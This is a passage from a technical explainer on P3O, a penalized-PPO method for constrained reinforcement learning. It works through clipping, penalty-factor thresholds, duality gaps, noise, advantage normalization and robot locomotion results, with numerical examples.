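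PPO would also produce this cost term if it treated negative cost as a reward. The term equals max(r·A_C, A_C − ε|A_C|), so a single sample can lower the cost estimate by at most ε|A_C| from its value at r = 1, but can raise it without limit.

The table gives the slope of one sample's cost term with respect to the ratio r. Gradient descent lowers r when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

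| Cost advantage | r below 1 − ε | r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_C > 0 (costlier than average) | 0 | A_C | A_C |
| A_C < 0 (cheaper than average) | A_C | A_C | 0 |

The slope is zero once the update has made a high-cost action much less likely or a low-cost action much more likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the slope keeps its full size however far the ratio has moved. Using a minimum instead of the maximum would reverse this, so the penalty would stop acting on a high-cost action once it became more than 1 + ε times as likely as before.

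These slopes apply only while the penalty is on. P3O applies the outer maximum once, to the estimate for the whole batch, rather than to each sample. When L_C is positive, every sample contributes its slope multiplied by κ, including samples of low-cost actions, which the penalty makes more likely. When L_C is negative, no sample contributes and P3O is ordinary PPO.

An action can have both a high reward and a high cost. Once its ratio passes 1 + ε, its reward term is flat but its cost term is not, so only the penalty acts on it.

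At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point, and Achiam and colleagues say the same of averages over the old and new policies' states. The first gradient step therefore follows the true gradient of the penalized objective, apart from sampling noise and errors in the advantage estimates. Later steps may not, and neither of P3O's theorems covers the effect of clipping.

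### One batch, worked through

In this example, ε = 0.2, κ = 20 and γ = 0.99, and the current policy's cost return exceeds the limit by 5. The batch has three samples, and the update has already moved their ratios away from 1.

| Sample | r | A_R | A_C | Reward term | Cost term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | max(0.65, 0.6) = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | min(−0.35, −0.4) = −0.4 | max(−0.28, −0.32) = −0.28 |
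| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Average | | | | 0.34 | 0.087 |

The reward loss L_R is −0.34. The violation contributes (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05, so L_C is 0.087 + 0.05 = 0.137. This is positive, so the penalty is 20 × 0.137 = 2.73 and the total loss is about 2.39.

At the start of the update, when all three ratios were 1, the cost terms averaged zero, L_C was 0.05 and the total loss was 0.77. The current ratios lower the reward loss by 0.11 but raise the penalty by 1.73, so the policy is now much worse by P3O's measure.

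Samples 1 and 2 are both outside the clip range in the direction that PPO favors, so their reward terms are flat and only their cost terms contribute to the slope. The total loss averages over the three samples, so its slope is 20 × 0.5/3 = 3.33 for sample 1 and 20 × (−0.4)/3 = −2.67 for sample 2. For sample 3, the reward and cost terms agree, and the slope is (−0.2 − 2)/3 = −0.73. The next step therefore makes the first action less likely, even though it has the highest reward advantage in the batch, and makes the other two more likely.

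If the current policy's cost return were instead 10 under the limit, the last term of L_C would be −0.1 and L_C would be −0.013. The penalty would then be zero, and only sample 3 would still contribute to the gradient. If the cost return were 5 under the limit, L_C would be 0.037. The penalty would be positive even though the current policy is feasible, because the new policy is predicted to violate the limit.

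Practitioners who use P3O may be running a different loss from the published one. In OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, P3O's cost term has no clipping, and the code adds the recorded episode cost minus the limit without multiplying by 1 − γ. For the batch above, the quantity inside the ReLU would be 5.087 instead of 0.137. The slopes would be the same, because the maximum is the unclipped value for every sample in that batch, but the penalty would switch on and off at different times. With an episode cost 5 under the limit, OmniSafe's quantity is −4.913, so its penalty is off where the published loss has it on. The predicted change in cost is usually small compared with the gap between episode cost and limit, so in practice OmniSafe's penalty depends mostly on whether the last measured cost was above the limit.

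The right value of κ also depends on how the penalized term is scaled. In CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues use the same clipped average of cost advantages, but they divide it by 1 − γ, whereas P3O multiplies the constraint violation by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a ReLU penalty on CSPO's scale would need a factor of 0.2 to have the same effect as κ = 20 in P3O.

### The training loop

P3O has an outer loop that collects data and an inner loop that updates the policy. In each round of the outer loop, the agent:

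1. runs the current policy and records states, actions, rewards and costs;
2. computes the discounted reward and cost that followed each step, and estimates the advantages A_R and A_C;
3. updates the policy with the inner loop;
4. refits the networks that predict future reward and future cost, which the next round needs for its advantages.

Ordinary PPO includes everything described so far except the cost measurements and the network that predicts cost. Each pass of the inner loop computes the clipped loss on the recorded data and takes one gradient step. It then multiplies κ by a constant ρ greater than 1, up to a ceiling κ_max, and checks the average KL divergence from the policy that collected the data. The inner loop ends after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the divergence is outside a chosen range [δ⁻, δ⁺].

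κ grows at every step whether or not the policy violates the limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as adaptive. With ρ = 1.01, for example, it would go from 1 to 20 in about 300 steps. Because κ grows, the user doesn't have to guess a large enough value at the start, but still has to choose ρ and the ceiling.

The loop stops when the divergence passes δ⁺ but keeps the parameters it has just reached, so the final policy of an update can lie outside the range. The lower limit, δ⁻, is meant to stop the loop when successive solutions barely differ. But the published algorithm measures the divergence from the policy at the start of the update. This is also tiny after the first step, so a positive δ⁻ could end an update almost immediately. The experiments set δ⁻ to 0 and δ⁺ to 0.01, and because a divergence is never negative, only the upper limit can stop the loop there.

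Zhang and colleagues list a fixed κ of 20 for all tasks in their experiments. They normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, because rewards and costs have different units in different tasks. They report that this lets one fixed κ work well across tasks. Normalization also affects how large κ has to be.

Normalizing the cost advantages also changes what the limit term should be, and the published loss does not include the correction. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which uses P3O to train a walking robot, gives it explicitly. If the cost advantages have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the term becomes

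((1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) + μ) / σ.

This follows from writing A_C as μ plus σ times the normalized advantage, then dividing the whole constraint by σ. In the worked batch, μ is 0 and σ is about 0.37, so the violation of 5 should contribute 0.134. Leaving the term at 0.05, its value before the division, would have the same effect as reducing the violation to 1.9.

### Several limits, several agents

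With several costs, the loss has one ReLU term for each, and the terms switch on and off independently. Each cost also needs its own advantages and its own network to predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with a limit of 25 on contact with hazards and 20 on contact with pillars. They use the same κ for every term, while the humanoid robot's loss has a separate factor for each cost. An extra limit adds only another term to the sum. CPO, by contrast, has to solve a small optimization problem to find the direction of each update, and with more than one limit this generally requires an inner loop.

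The multi-agent version, MAP3O, applies P3O's loss to several agents that share one reward and one cost but see different parts of the environment. In the test task, three agents must reach three destinations, and the cost is 1 whenever any two collide. In the decentralized variant, each agent learns only from its own observations. The other variant trains the networks that predict reward and cost on all the agents' observations, while each agent's policy still acts on its own.

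### The contrast with a logarithmic barrier

The method that Zhang and colleagues consider closest to P3O is Interior-point Policy Optimization, which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, built by adding a logarithmic barrier to PPO's clipped objective. For each cost, IPO adds

log(d − J_C) / t

to the quantity it maximizes. A larger t makes the barrier weaker until the cost is very close to the limit.

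Liu and colleagues prove that IPO's solution falls short of the constrained optimum by at most m/t, where m is the number of limits. In the earlier barrier example, the logarithm had a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to t = 10, and the return fell short by exactly 1/t. But IPO errs toward safety, and t is fairly easy to tune. Liu and colleagues found that reward and cost both rise with t, so a binary search can find a suitable value, although larger values slow convergence.

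IPO's barrier also acts on policies that already meet the limit. In one task, an agent collects apples and tries to avoid bombs. With a limit of one bomb per episode, which barely affected the achievable reward, IPO kept reducing the cost and ended at about 0.25 bombs, while CPO let the cost rise to the limit. P3O's penalty is zero below the limit, so P3O also reduces the cost further only if that raises reward. This is an advantage if the designer wants exactly that limit, but it leaves no margin for error.

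The larger practical difference is that IPO's barrier requires a feasible starting policy. A randomly initialized network may not be feasible, in which case IPO needs a separate recovery phase to find a policy that is. P3O doesn't need this phase because it uses the same loss to reduce the violation first and improve reward later.

A barrier can work from an infeasible start if the limit moves. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) builds on IPO instead of P3O to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with more than ten constraints. It sets each limit according to the current policy's performance, and the barrier's steep slope near that limit guides the policy toward the region the designer wants. P3O does not need moving limits, but its κ must be large enough.

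## Does the equivalence still hold for neural networks, clipped losses and sampled data?

The equivalence does not hold exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the whole CMDP has the same solutions whether the limit is a constraint or a ReLU penalty. The current policy is only a reference point in the penalized version, so a single update that solved it would finish training. On most of their tasks, P3O makes about 330 updates (10 million steps in batches of 30,000), and each update minimizes a different loss. It trains a neural network, averages over the old policy's states, clips the ratios and estimates every quantity from a finite batch. Theorem 2 bounds the error from using the old policy's states, but the P3O paper has no theorem for the neural network, the clipping or the finite batches.

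### Where the proof needs all policies

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the constrained optimum also optimizes the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the optimum satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require complementary slackness and that the slope of the return equal λ times the slope of the cost. Satisfying these conditions makes a point a global optimum of the Lagrangian if the problem is convex, but not necessarily if it is nonconvex. The earlier example with a bonus for consistent risk-taking satisfies them at p = 0.25 with λ = 2, so κ = 2 would be large enough under Theorem 1, but the exactness threshold there is 5.

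The assumption does hold if the agent can choose among all policies in a finite CMDP. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. Return and cost are both linear in x. The shares that some policy can produce are the nonnegative ones that satisfy, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ·Σ x(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′),

where μ is the starting distribution, P gives the transition probabilities, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The equation means that time spent in a state has to come from starting there or from arriving there. Everything is linear, so the CMDP is a linear program in x, and the optimum of a linear program always optimizes the Lagrangian for some multiplier.

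Researchers usually express this as a *duality gap*. For each λ, the Lagrangian has a highest value over all policies. The gap is the lowest of these values minus the best feasible return, and it is never negative. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap. Their result would have supplied the missing step for unrestricted policies, but the P3O paper cites it only in its survey of Lagrangian methods.

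A neural network cannot represent every policy. Suppose that in the two-action problem only p = 0, 0.2 and 1 are available. The best feasible policy is then p = 0.2, with a return of 1.4. Always taking the risk (p = 1) gives 1.6 more return but violates the constraint by 0.75, so the exactness threshold rises from 2 to 1.6/0.75 ≈ 2.13. With κ = 2.1, p = 1 scores 3 − 2.1 × 0.75 = 1.425, which is higher than the best feasible policy's 1.4. The Lagrangian's maximum over the available policies is still smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 1.5, so the duality gap is 0.1.

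The threshold can rise much further. If p = 0.26 is available too, it gives 0.12 more return than p = 0.2 for a violation of only 0.01, and the threshold jumps to 12. But a factor below 12 does little harm here. With κ = 3, the best available policy is p = 0.26, which is barely over the limit. In general, let g be the duality gap and λ the multiplier that attains the lowest maximum. Every available policy's return is then at most g + λ·violation above that of the best feasible one. A policy that maximizes the penalized objective must make up for its penalty, so κ·violation ≤ g + λ·violation, and

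violation ≤ g / (κ − λ).

So if the gap is small, a fixed penalty factor well above λ keeps the violation small, even when that factor is far below the exactness threshold.

The size of the gap depends on which policies the network can represent. For continuous actions such as motor commands, PPO usually has the network output the center and width of a bell curve. A single bell curve cannot represent a policy that swerves left or right with equal probability but never goes straight. By contrast, a table with one adjustable number per state and action can come as close as desired to any policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves this for softmax policies, which turn such numbers into probabilities. To get within ε of any policy, the numbers need a range that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

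### Hidden convexity

Gradient ascent may not find the right policy even when the policy class contains it. In the two-action problem, a network would typically output a number θ and convert it to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The return is then an S-shaped function of θ, neither convex nor concave. The exactness threshold is still 2, since it depends only on which pairs of return and cost are achievable. The gradient with respect to θ is the gradient with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p), which is always positive, so gradient ascent moves in the same direction as before, but very slowly when p is near 0 or 1. The multiplier is about 0.001 at p = 0.999, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5.

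This is a simple case of *hidden convexity*, where a problem looks nonconvex in its parameters but is convex after a change of variables. For a CMDP, the new variables are the visit shares x. Wolf and colleagues use this to prove that penalty methods can reach the global optimum. Because the penalized problem is convex in x, a policy whose visit shares lie a fraction α of the way from the current policy's to the optimal policy's has at most 1 − α times the current error. If the change of variables has a well-behaved inverse, this policy's parameters are also close to the current ones when α is small. A method that searches near the current parameters therefore does at least about as well, and repeating the search shrinks the error toward zero without getting stuck in a bad local optimum.

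They prove separate results for the ReLU and quadratic penalties, where ν is the Lagrange multiplier and ε is the target accuracy for both return and violation. Any fixed factor of at least 2ν + 2 is enough for the ReLU penalty, however small ε is, but the quadratic penalty needs a factor that grows in proportion to 1/ε. In the two-action problem, where ν = 2, their formulas give a factor of 6 for the ReLU penalty and about 1,335 for the quadratic penalty at ε = 0.01.

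The factor of 2ν + 2 is larger than the classical threshold because no real optimizer finds the exact maximum. By the tangent bound, a policy whose penalized score is within e of the maximum has a violation of at most e/(κ − λ). In the two-action problem with e = 0.01, the violation can reach 0.1 when κ = 2.1 but at most 0.0025 when κ = 6. A factor just above the multiplier is exact in theory but makes the result very sensitive to optimization error.

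When the return or cost is not smooth, the ReLU penalty also needs fewer gradient evaluations. Their number grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic terms, compared with 1/ε⁶ for the quadratic penalty. When the return and cost are both smooth, the quadratic penalty needs only about 1/ε².

These theorems support the ReLU penalty more than they support P3O. The ReLU result applies to a method that uses the exact return and cost, does not clip, and solves a well-behaved problem around the current policy at each step. For sampled data, Wolf and colleagues analyze only the quadratic penalty, and they apply it to exploration, where the agent tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible within a limit.

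They also assume finitely many states and actions, and parameters that correspond one-to-one with visit shares, at least locally. A typical network does not fit the one-to-one assumption well. If it has more parameters than there are independent visit shares, many parameter settings give the same policy. If it has fewer, it usually can't represent the blends of policies that the proof relies on.

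### When clipping puts the limit out of reach

Clipping lets each sample lower the cost estimate by at most ε|A_C| during an update, where ε is again the clipping range. The cost advantages average zero at the start, so the ReLU can reach zero only if

(1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ ε·E|A_C|.

With γ = 0.99, a cost return of 60 and a limit of 25, the left side is 0.35, so with ε = 0.2 the cost advantages must average at least 1.75 in absolute value. A typical recorded action would then have to change the expected discounted cost by at least 1.75, which is a lot for one of the thousand small movements in a robot's episode.

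Normalizing the advantages can put a fixed cap on how far an update can lower the cost estimate. Normalized advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1 and the estimate can fall by at most 0.2. If the code leaves the limit term unscaled, as the published loss does, no update can bring the ReLU to zero when the cost return exceeds the limit by more than 20, whatever the task.

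Such an update would have no solution under a hard constraint. In P3O, the penalty stays active throughout, and the loss becomes L_R + κL_C. The same fixed weight on cost failed in the two-action problem, where it drove p to 0. It does less harm in a clipped update because the cost term becomes flat once the ratios leave the clipping range. The reward term still has a gradient in that direction, since clipping never caps the loss from making a good action less likely, so the update stops near the edge of the range.

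The table follows the two-action problem from p = 0.5 with κ = 20 and a limit of 0.25. It assumes exact advantages and minimizes the clipped loss fully in each update. (An episode is a single decision, so there is no factor of 1 − γ.)

| Update | p at start | Violation | Largest possible fall in the clipped estimate | p at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.096 | 0.28 |
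| 3 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.081 | 0.25 |

The agent cannot reach the limit in the first two updates, but it reaches the constrained optimum in the third. P3O's divergence limit of 0.01 would slow this down by stopping the first update near p = 0.43.

With κ = 3 the sequence is 0.5, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256, 0.25. The second update now stops at 0.32, where the risky action's ratio reaches 0.8 and its cost term becomes flat. Lowering p further would reduce the penalty only through the safe action's cost term, by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 per unit of p, but would reduce the return by 2 per unit. Clipping can therefore weaken the penalty's gradient partway through an update without weakening the reward's gradient.

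Clipping preserves exactness for a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state. The clipped reward estimate is concave because it is an average of minimums of linear functions, and the clipped cost estimate is convex because it is an average of maximums. The classical theorem therefore applies to the clipped per-update problem if some policy is strictly feasible for it. But that problem has its own multiplier, which can be larger than the CMDP's. Starting from p = 0.32, the clipped cost estimate meets the limit only when p falls to about 0.237. Near that point, lowering p reduces the return by 2 per unit of p and the clipped cost estimate by only 0.32, so the multiplier is 2/0.32 = 6.25. A penalty factor of 3 is large enough for the CMDP but not for this update. A factor of 20 is large enough for both, though it moves p slightly below the limit before the next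 update brings it back to 0.25.

Once the agent reaches the constrained optimum, P3O has no reason to leave it. If the optimum is over all policies, it maximizes the Lagrangian, so no action in any state it visits has a positive advantage for the combined reward, R − λC. Averaged over those states, every new policy then satisfies

E[r·A_R] ≤ λ·E[r·A_C].

When the limit binds and κ ≥ λ, any estimated gain in return therefore comes with a penalty at least as large. When the limit does not bind, λ is zero and there is no estimated gain. Clipping can only lower the reward estimate and raise the cost estimate, and it changes neither when the ratios are all 1, so no policy has a lower clipped loss than the optimum. With exact advantages, the equivalence still holds in the sense that training can stop at the optimum, but this does not guarantee that training will reach it.

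### What noise does to the kink

P3O has to estimate the quantity inside the ReLU, and errors in that estimate bias the penalty upward because an overestimate can raise it but an underestimate cannot push it below zero. Suppose the policy is exactly at the limit and the estimate is normally distributed around the true value of zero with standard deviation s. The penalty should be zero, but its average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The bias falls to about 0.08s when the true value is one standard deviation from zero in either direction, and to below 0.01s at two.

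The effect on the slope matters more. The penalty contributes its full slope κ in batches where the estimate is positive and nothing in the others. Averaged over many batches, the slope is κ times the probability that the estimate is positive, so it rises gradually from 0 to κ instead of jumping at the limit. Training settles where the average slope equals λ, which means the penalty is on in a fraction λ/κ of the batches. For λ = 2:

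| κ | Batches with the penalty on | Where the policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 95% | 1.67s over the limit |
| 3 | 67% | 0.43s over |
| 4 | 50% | at the limit |
| 20 | 10% | 1.28s under |

With exact data, all four factors would give the same policy. With noisy data, κ sets a safety margin, much as the weight of a logarithmic barrier does. (This calculation assumes small updates and noise that doesn't depend on the policy.)

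The margin can be large. On most tasks, Zhang and colleagues use batches of 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 30, the batch average would have a standard error of about 5.5. With λ = 2 and κ = 20, the agent would settle about 7 below a limit of 25. Halving that margin would take four times as many episodes per batch.

Using the same batch to determine both whether the penalty is on and its direction adds another source of bias. If a few unlucky episodes take the measured cost over the limit, the penalty acts on advantages estimated from those same episodes. Wolf and colleagues address a similar problem for the quadratic penalty, whose gradient is proportional to the violation times the gradient of the cost. Estimating both factors from one batch gives a biased product, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their proof controls the bias with large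 batches. The total number of sampled runs grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the target error, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. They expect this to be pessimistic, and their experiments suggest that smaller batches are enough. But the proof relies on a smooth penalty, so it does not cover the ReLU penalty, whose gradient jumps at the limit.

### A penalty that works as a switch

The OmniSafe code for P3O adds the total episode cost minus the limit to the per-step average E[r·A_C]. That total is also undiscounted. The benchmark results in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* list episode costs above 900 for ordinary PPO, whereas a total discounted at 0.99 could not exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

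Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a total cost of 60, and the limit is 25. The excess is 35 for the episode, or 0.035 per step. The code adds 35, so E[r·A_C] would have to fall to −35 for the penalty to switch off during the update.

When the new policy's average divergence from the old one is 0.01, the probability ratios r have a standard deviation of roughly √(2 × 0.01) = 0.14, so E[r·A_C] can change by at most about 0.14 standard deviations of the cost advantages. If that standard deviation is 1, the penalty can switch on or off during an update only when the measured episode cost is within about 0.14 of the limit of 25. Otherwise the penalty stays on or off for the whole update, depending on the last measured cost.

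The published loss can stop partway through an update, when the predicted cost meets the limit, but a switch that depends only on the last measured cost cannot. Suppose an update can change p by at most 0.1 in the two-action problem, and p is now 0.3. A penalty with a kink at the limit takes p to 0.25 and keeps it there. The switch takes p to 0.2 and turns off, then ordinary PPO raises p to 0.3 and the switch turns on again. The average cost is still at the limit, and smaller updates would give smaller swings, but about half of the policies violate the limit, and the last one may be among them.

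OmniSafe also leaves the cost ratio unclipped. While the penalty is on, the cost term therefore keeps favoring a higher ratio for a low-cost action even above 1.2, and only other safeguards, such as early stopping or a cap on gradient size, limit the change. This does not look like a coding mistake, because the library's reference page, *Penalty Function Algorithms*, gives the same unclipped formula.

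A value of κ from the P3O paper also has a different effect in OmniSafe, which has options to standardize the reward and cost advantages. For rewards, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but for costs it only subtracts the mean. With both options on, the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 1, while the cost advantages keep the scale of the task. If the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1, a κ of 20 has the same effect on the gradient as a κ of 2 with fully normalized advantages. If their standard deviation is 5, the same κ is equivalent to 100.

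Other implementations vary κ. The base settings for P3O in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, start κ at 0.01 and multiply it by 1.1 with each increase. κ would need 56 increases to pass 2, the threshold in the two-action problem, and until then even a perfect optimizer would produce a policy that violates the limit.

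## How large must the penalty be?

In the two-action problem, κ must exceed 2, the slope of the graph of best return against allowed cost. That graph is easy to draw for two actions, but for a robot we don't know it before training, so we don't know the multiplier λ either. Given a safe policy, though, we can compute an upper bound on λ.

### A bound from one safe policy

As the proof of the theorem showed, every strictly feasible policy π_s gives the bound

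λ ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_s)) / (d − J_C(π_s)).

The denominator is the policy's slack, the gap between its cost return and the limit. In the two-action problem, the policy that always takes the safe action has a slack of 0.25. Its bound is exactly λ because the policy lies on the curve of best returns, which is linear up to the limit.

The numerator contains J_R(π*), the return that training is supposed to find, but any upper bound on it will do instead. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, every return is between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A safe policy with a slack of 5 then gives λ ≤ 100/5 = 20, so any κ above 20 is large enough. (P3O's κ is also 20, but this is a coincidence, because P3O measures rewards and costs in different units.)

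This kind of bound is often loose. In the two-action problem, knowing only that rewards are between 1 and 3 gives a bound of (3 − 1)/0.25 = 8, four times the true multiplier. For a robot, a return of 100 would require the maximum reward at every step, which may be impossible even without a cost limit. A run of ordinary PPO gives a more realistic figure if it comes close to the best unconstrained return.

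The choice of safe policy affects the bound just as much. A robot that stands still may have plenty of slack but almost no return, while a policy with a higher return usually has less slack. In the two-action problem, a policy with a return of 1 and a slack of only 0.01 would give a bound of 50. The best choice is a policy with both a high return and plenty of slack, but finding one would already solve much of the problem.

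With several limits, by the same argument, the sum of each multiplier times its slack is at most the gap in return. Each multiplier λ_i is therefore at most that gap divided by the policy's slack under limit i. If the gap is 100 and the slacks are 5 and 20, the multipliers are at most 20 and 5, but they cannot both be that large.

Many robotics tasks have no strictly feasible policy. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth et al., 2023) sets every limit to zero, and *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* does the same for its limits on closeness to obstacles, joint angles and self-collision. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so no policy has any slack and the formula divides by zero. The multiplier may still be finite, as it is in a finite CMDP, but the formula can't bound it.

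The bound also assumes that the agent can choose among all policies. When a neural network can represent only some of them, the exactness threshold can exceed λ, as it did when only a few values of p were available.

### A single update can need more

P3O solves a series of per-update problems rather than the whole CMDP at once, and each problem has its own multiplier. The clipped update from p = 0.32 needed a penalty factor above 6.25, although the CMDP needed only 2. This also happens without clipping, because each update can change the policy only by a limited amount.

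Close to the current policy, return and cost are roughly linear in the network's parameters. A cap on the KL divergence keeps the change in parameters inside an ellipsoid, and rescaling the coordinates turns this into a ball. With two parameters it is a disc. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in the parameters, and suppose that a step raises the return by x₁ and the cost by 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. If the cost has to fall by s to meet the limit, the per-update problem is

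maximize x₁ subject to 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≤ −s and x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.

The best step is where the limit's line crosses the edge of the disc, and it changes the return by 0.8√(1 − s²) − 0.6s. The multiplier is the rate at which this falls as s increases:

λ(s) = 0.6 + 0.8s/√(1 − s²).

| Required fall in cost, s | Best change in return | Multiplier λ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.67 |
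| 0.99 | −0.48 | 6.2 |
| 0.9999 | −0.59 | 57 |

As s approaches 1, the step has to point almost exactly in the direction that reduces cost fastest. Turning it slightly would hardly change the cost but would change the return much more, so the last bit of cost reduction sacrifices a lot of return per unit of cost. The multiplier grows without bound, so it exceeds any fixed κ for some s below 1. At s = 1 only one step meets the limit, and for s > 1 none does.

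Suppose s is 0.99 and κ is 3. The penalized step follows the gradient of the return minus three times the gradient of the cost, which is (1 − 1.8, −2.4) = (−0.8, −2.4), until it reaches the edge of the disc at about (−0.316, −0.949). This lowers the cost by 0.949 instead of the required 0.99. It lowers the return by 0.316, whereas the step that meets the limit lowers it by 0.481.

The next update makes up the shortfall. The cost has to fall by only 0.041, and the multiplier for that reduction is 0.63. Because κ = 3 exceeds this multiplier, the step meets the limit exactly.

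Falling short can even be better over several updates. Suppose the cost has to fall by 5 and the gradients stay constant. Cutting the cost as fast as possible takes five updates, each lowering the return by 0.6. With κ = 3 it takes six updates. After six updates both methods are at the limit, but the fastest method has a net loss of 2.2 in return, compared with 0.96 for κ = 3.

This does not help if every policy used during training must respect the limit. If only the final policy must, the multipliers that matter most are those of updates near the limit. At s = 0 the multiplier is 0.6, and a κ below that fails more seriously. With κ = 0.5, the penalized step raises the cost by 0.12 even though the policy is already over the limit. Once the policy reaches the constrained optimum, a κ above the CMDP's own multiplier is enough to keep it there.

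The exactness theorem of Milosevic and colleagues applies to a single update and requires κ to be at least as large as that update's multiplier. Their algorithm, C3PO, uses a κ chosen in advance and doesn't calculate the multiplier, so the theorem may cover some updates in a run and not others.

### Which units is κ in?

The penalty factor κ is measured in units of return per unit of cost. If a designer counted each step in a hazard as 10 instead of 1, and multiplied the limit by 10, the task would be the same but λ would be a tenth as large. A value of κ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the reward and the cost.

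Normalizing the advantages is meant to remove these scales. Let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages in a batch. While the penalty is on, the normalized loss weighs A_R/σ_R against κA_C/σ_C. Multiplying both by σ_R doesn't change the direction of the update, and it gives

A_R − (κ·σ_R/σ_C)·A_C.

The effective factor, κ·σ_R/σ_C, must exceed λ. In the two-action problem, σ_R is twice σ_C for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the threshold for κ falls from 2 to 1.

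The new threshold is 1 in general because, at an optimum over all policies, every action the policy takes satisfies A_R = λA_C. If one action did better, the policy could improve the Lagrangian by taking it more often. So σ_R = λσ_C, and the effective factor is κλ, which exceeds λ whenever κ is above 1. With exact advantages, normalization therefore replaces the unknown threshold λ with a threshold of 1. This may be part of why Zhang and colleagues found that one fixed κ worked well across tasks.

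Real training differs from this in several ways. If the optimal policy is deterministic, the advantages of the actions it takes are all zero, so their standard deviations are zero and can't be used as divisors. Advantage estimates also contain errors, which add to both standard deviations. If errors doubled σ_C and left σ_R unchanged, the threshold would be 2 instead of 1. Away from the optimum, σ_R/σ_C can take almost any value.

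The effective factor also changes during training, even when κ is fixed. Suppose the cost is 1 on a fraction q of steps, and ignore the later consequences of each action. Then σ_C is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.3 when q is 10% and about 0.03 when q is 0.1%. If σ_R stays the same, the effective factor rises almost tenfold as the agent learns to avoid the cost and q falls from 10% to 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues count this as a benefit, because it keeps the cost signal from vanishing when violations are rare. But dividing by a small number magnifies errors. They found that when a policy almost never incurred a cost, the network often predicted negative costs, which are impossible. Adding an output layer that can't go below zero reduced violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode in a task with torque limits, with almost no change in reward.

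#### Keeping the kink in place

If the loss divides the cost advantages by σ_C but not the limit term, the penalty becomes zero once the predicted cost return has fallen by σ_C times the violation.

Suppose the policy's cost is 10 over the limit. With σ_C = 0.1, the penalty switches off once the predicted cost has fallen by 1, so the update removes only a tenth of the violation. With σ_C = 3, the penalty stays on until the predicted cost is 20 *under* the limit, and a policy that starts 10 under the limit could raise its predicted cost by 30 before the penalty switched on. Without clipping or some other cap on the size of updates, the policy's cost could swing back and forth across the limit by growing amounts. If the policy is exactly at the limit, σ_C has no effect because it multiplies a violation of zero.

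N-P3O, Lee and colleagues' normalized version of P3O, rescales the limit term in the same way the humanoid robot's loss later did, so the penalty switches off at the same predicted cost as without normalization.

The rescaled term also adds back the mean that normalization subtracts. This restores the original constraint, including any estimation error. Exact advantages average zero under the current policy, so a nonzero mean comes from that error. With γ = 0.99, a mean of 0.05 has the same effect on the penalty as lowering the limit by 5.

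Lee and colleagues compared the two versions on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, which had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping its joint velocities below 6 radians per second. Their plain P3O normalized the reward advantages but not the cost advantages.

| Method | κ | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | – | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.8 |
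| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.2 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 3.0 |
| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.3 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

Plain P3O needed five tries and a penalty factor of κ = 120 to get below one violation per episode, while N-P3O did so on the first try with κ = 1. The two penalty factors would have the same effect on the gradient if the cost advantages had a standard deviation of about 1/120, which is plausible when violations are this rare.

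The gap between 0.96 and 0.49 violations is small compared with the spread (standard deviations of 1.35 and 0.88), so the main gain was less tuning effort. Lee and colleagues list only one value of κ for N-P3O in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how sensitive the method is to κ. The published version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

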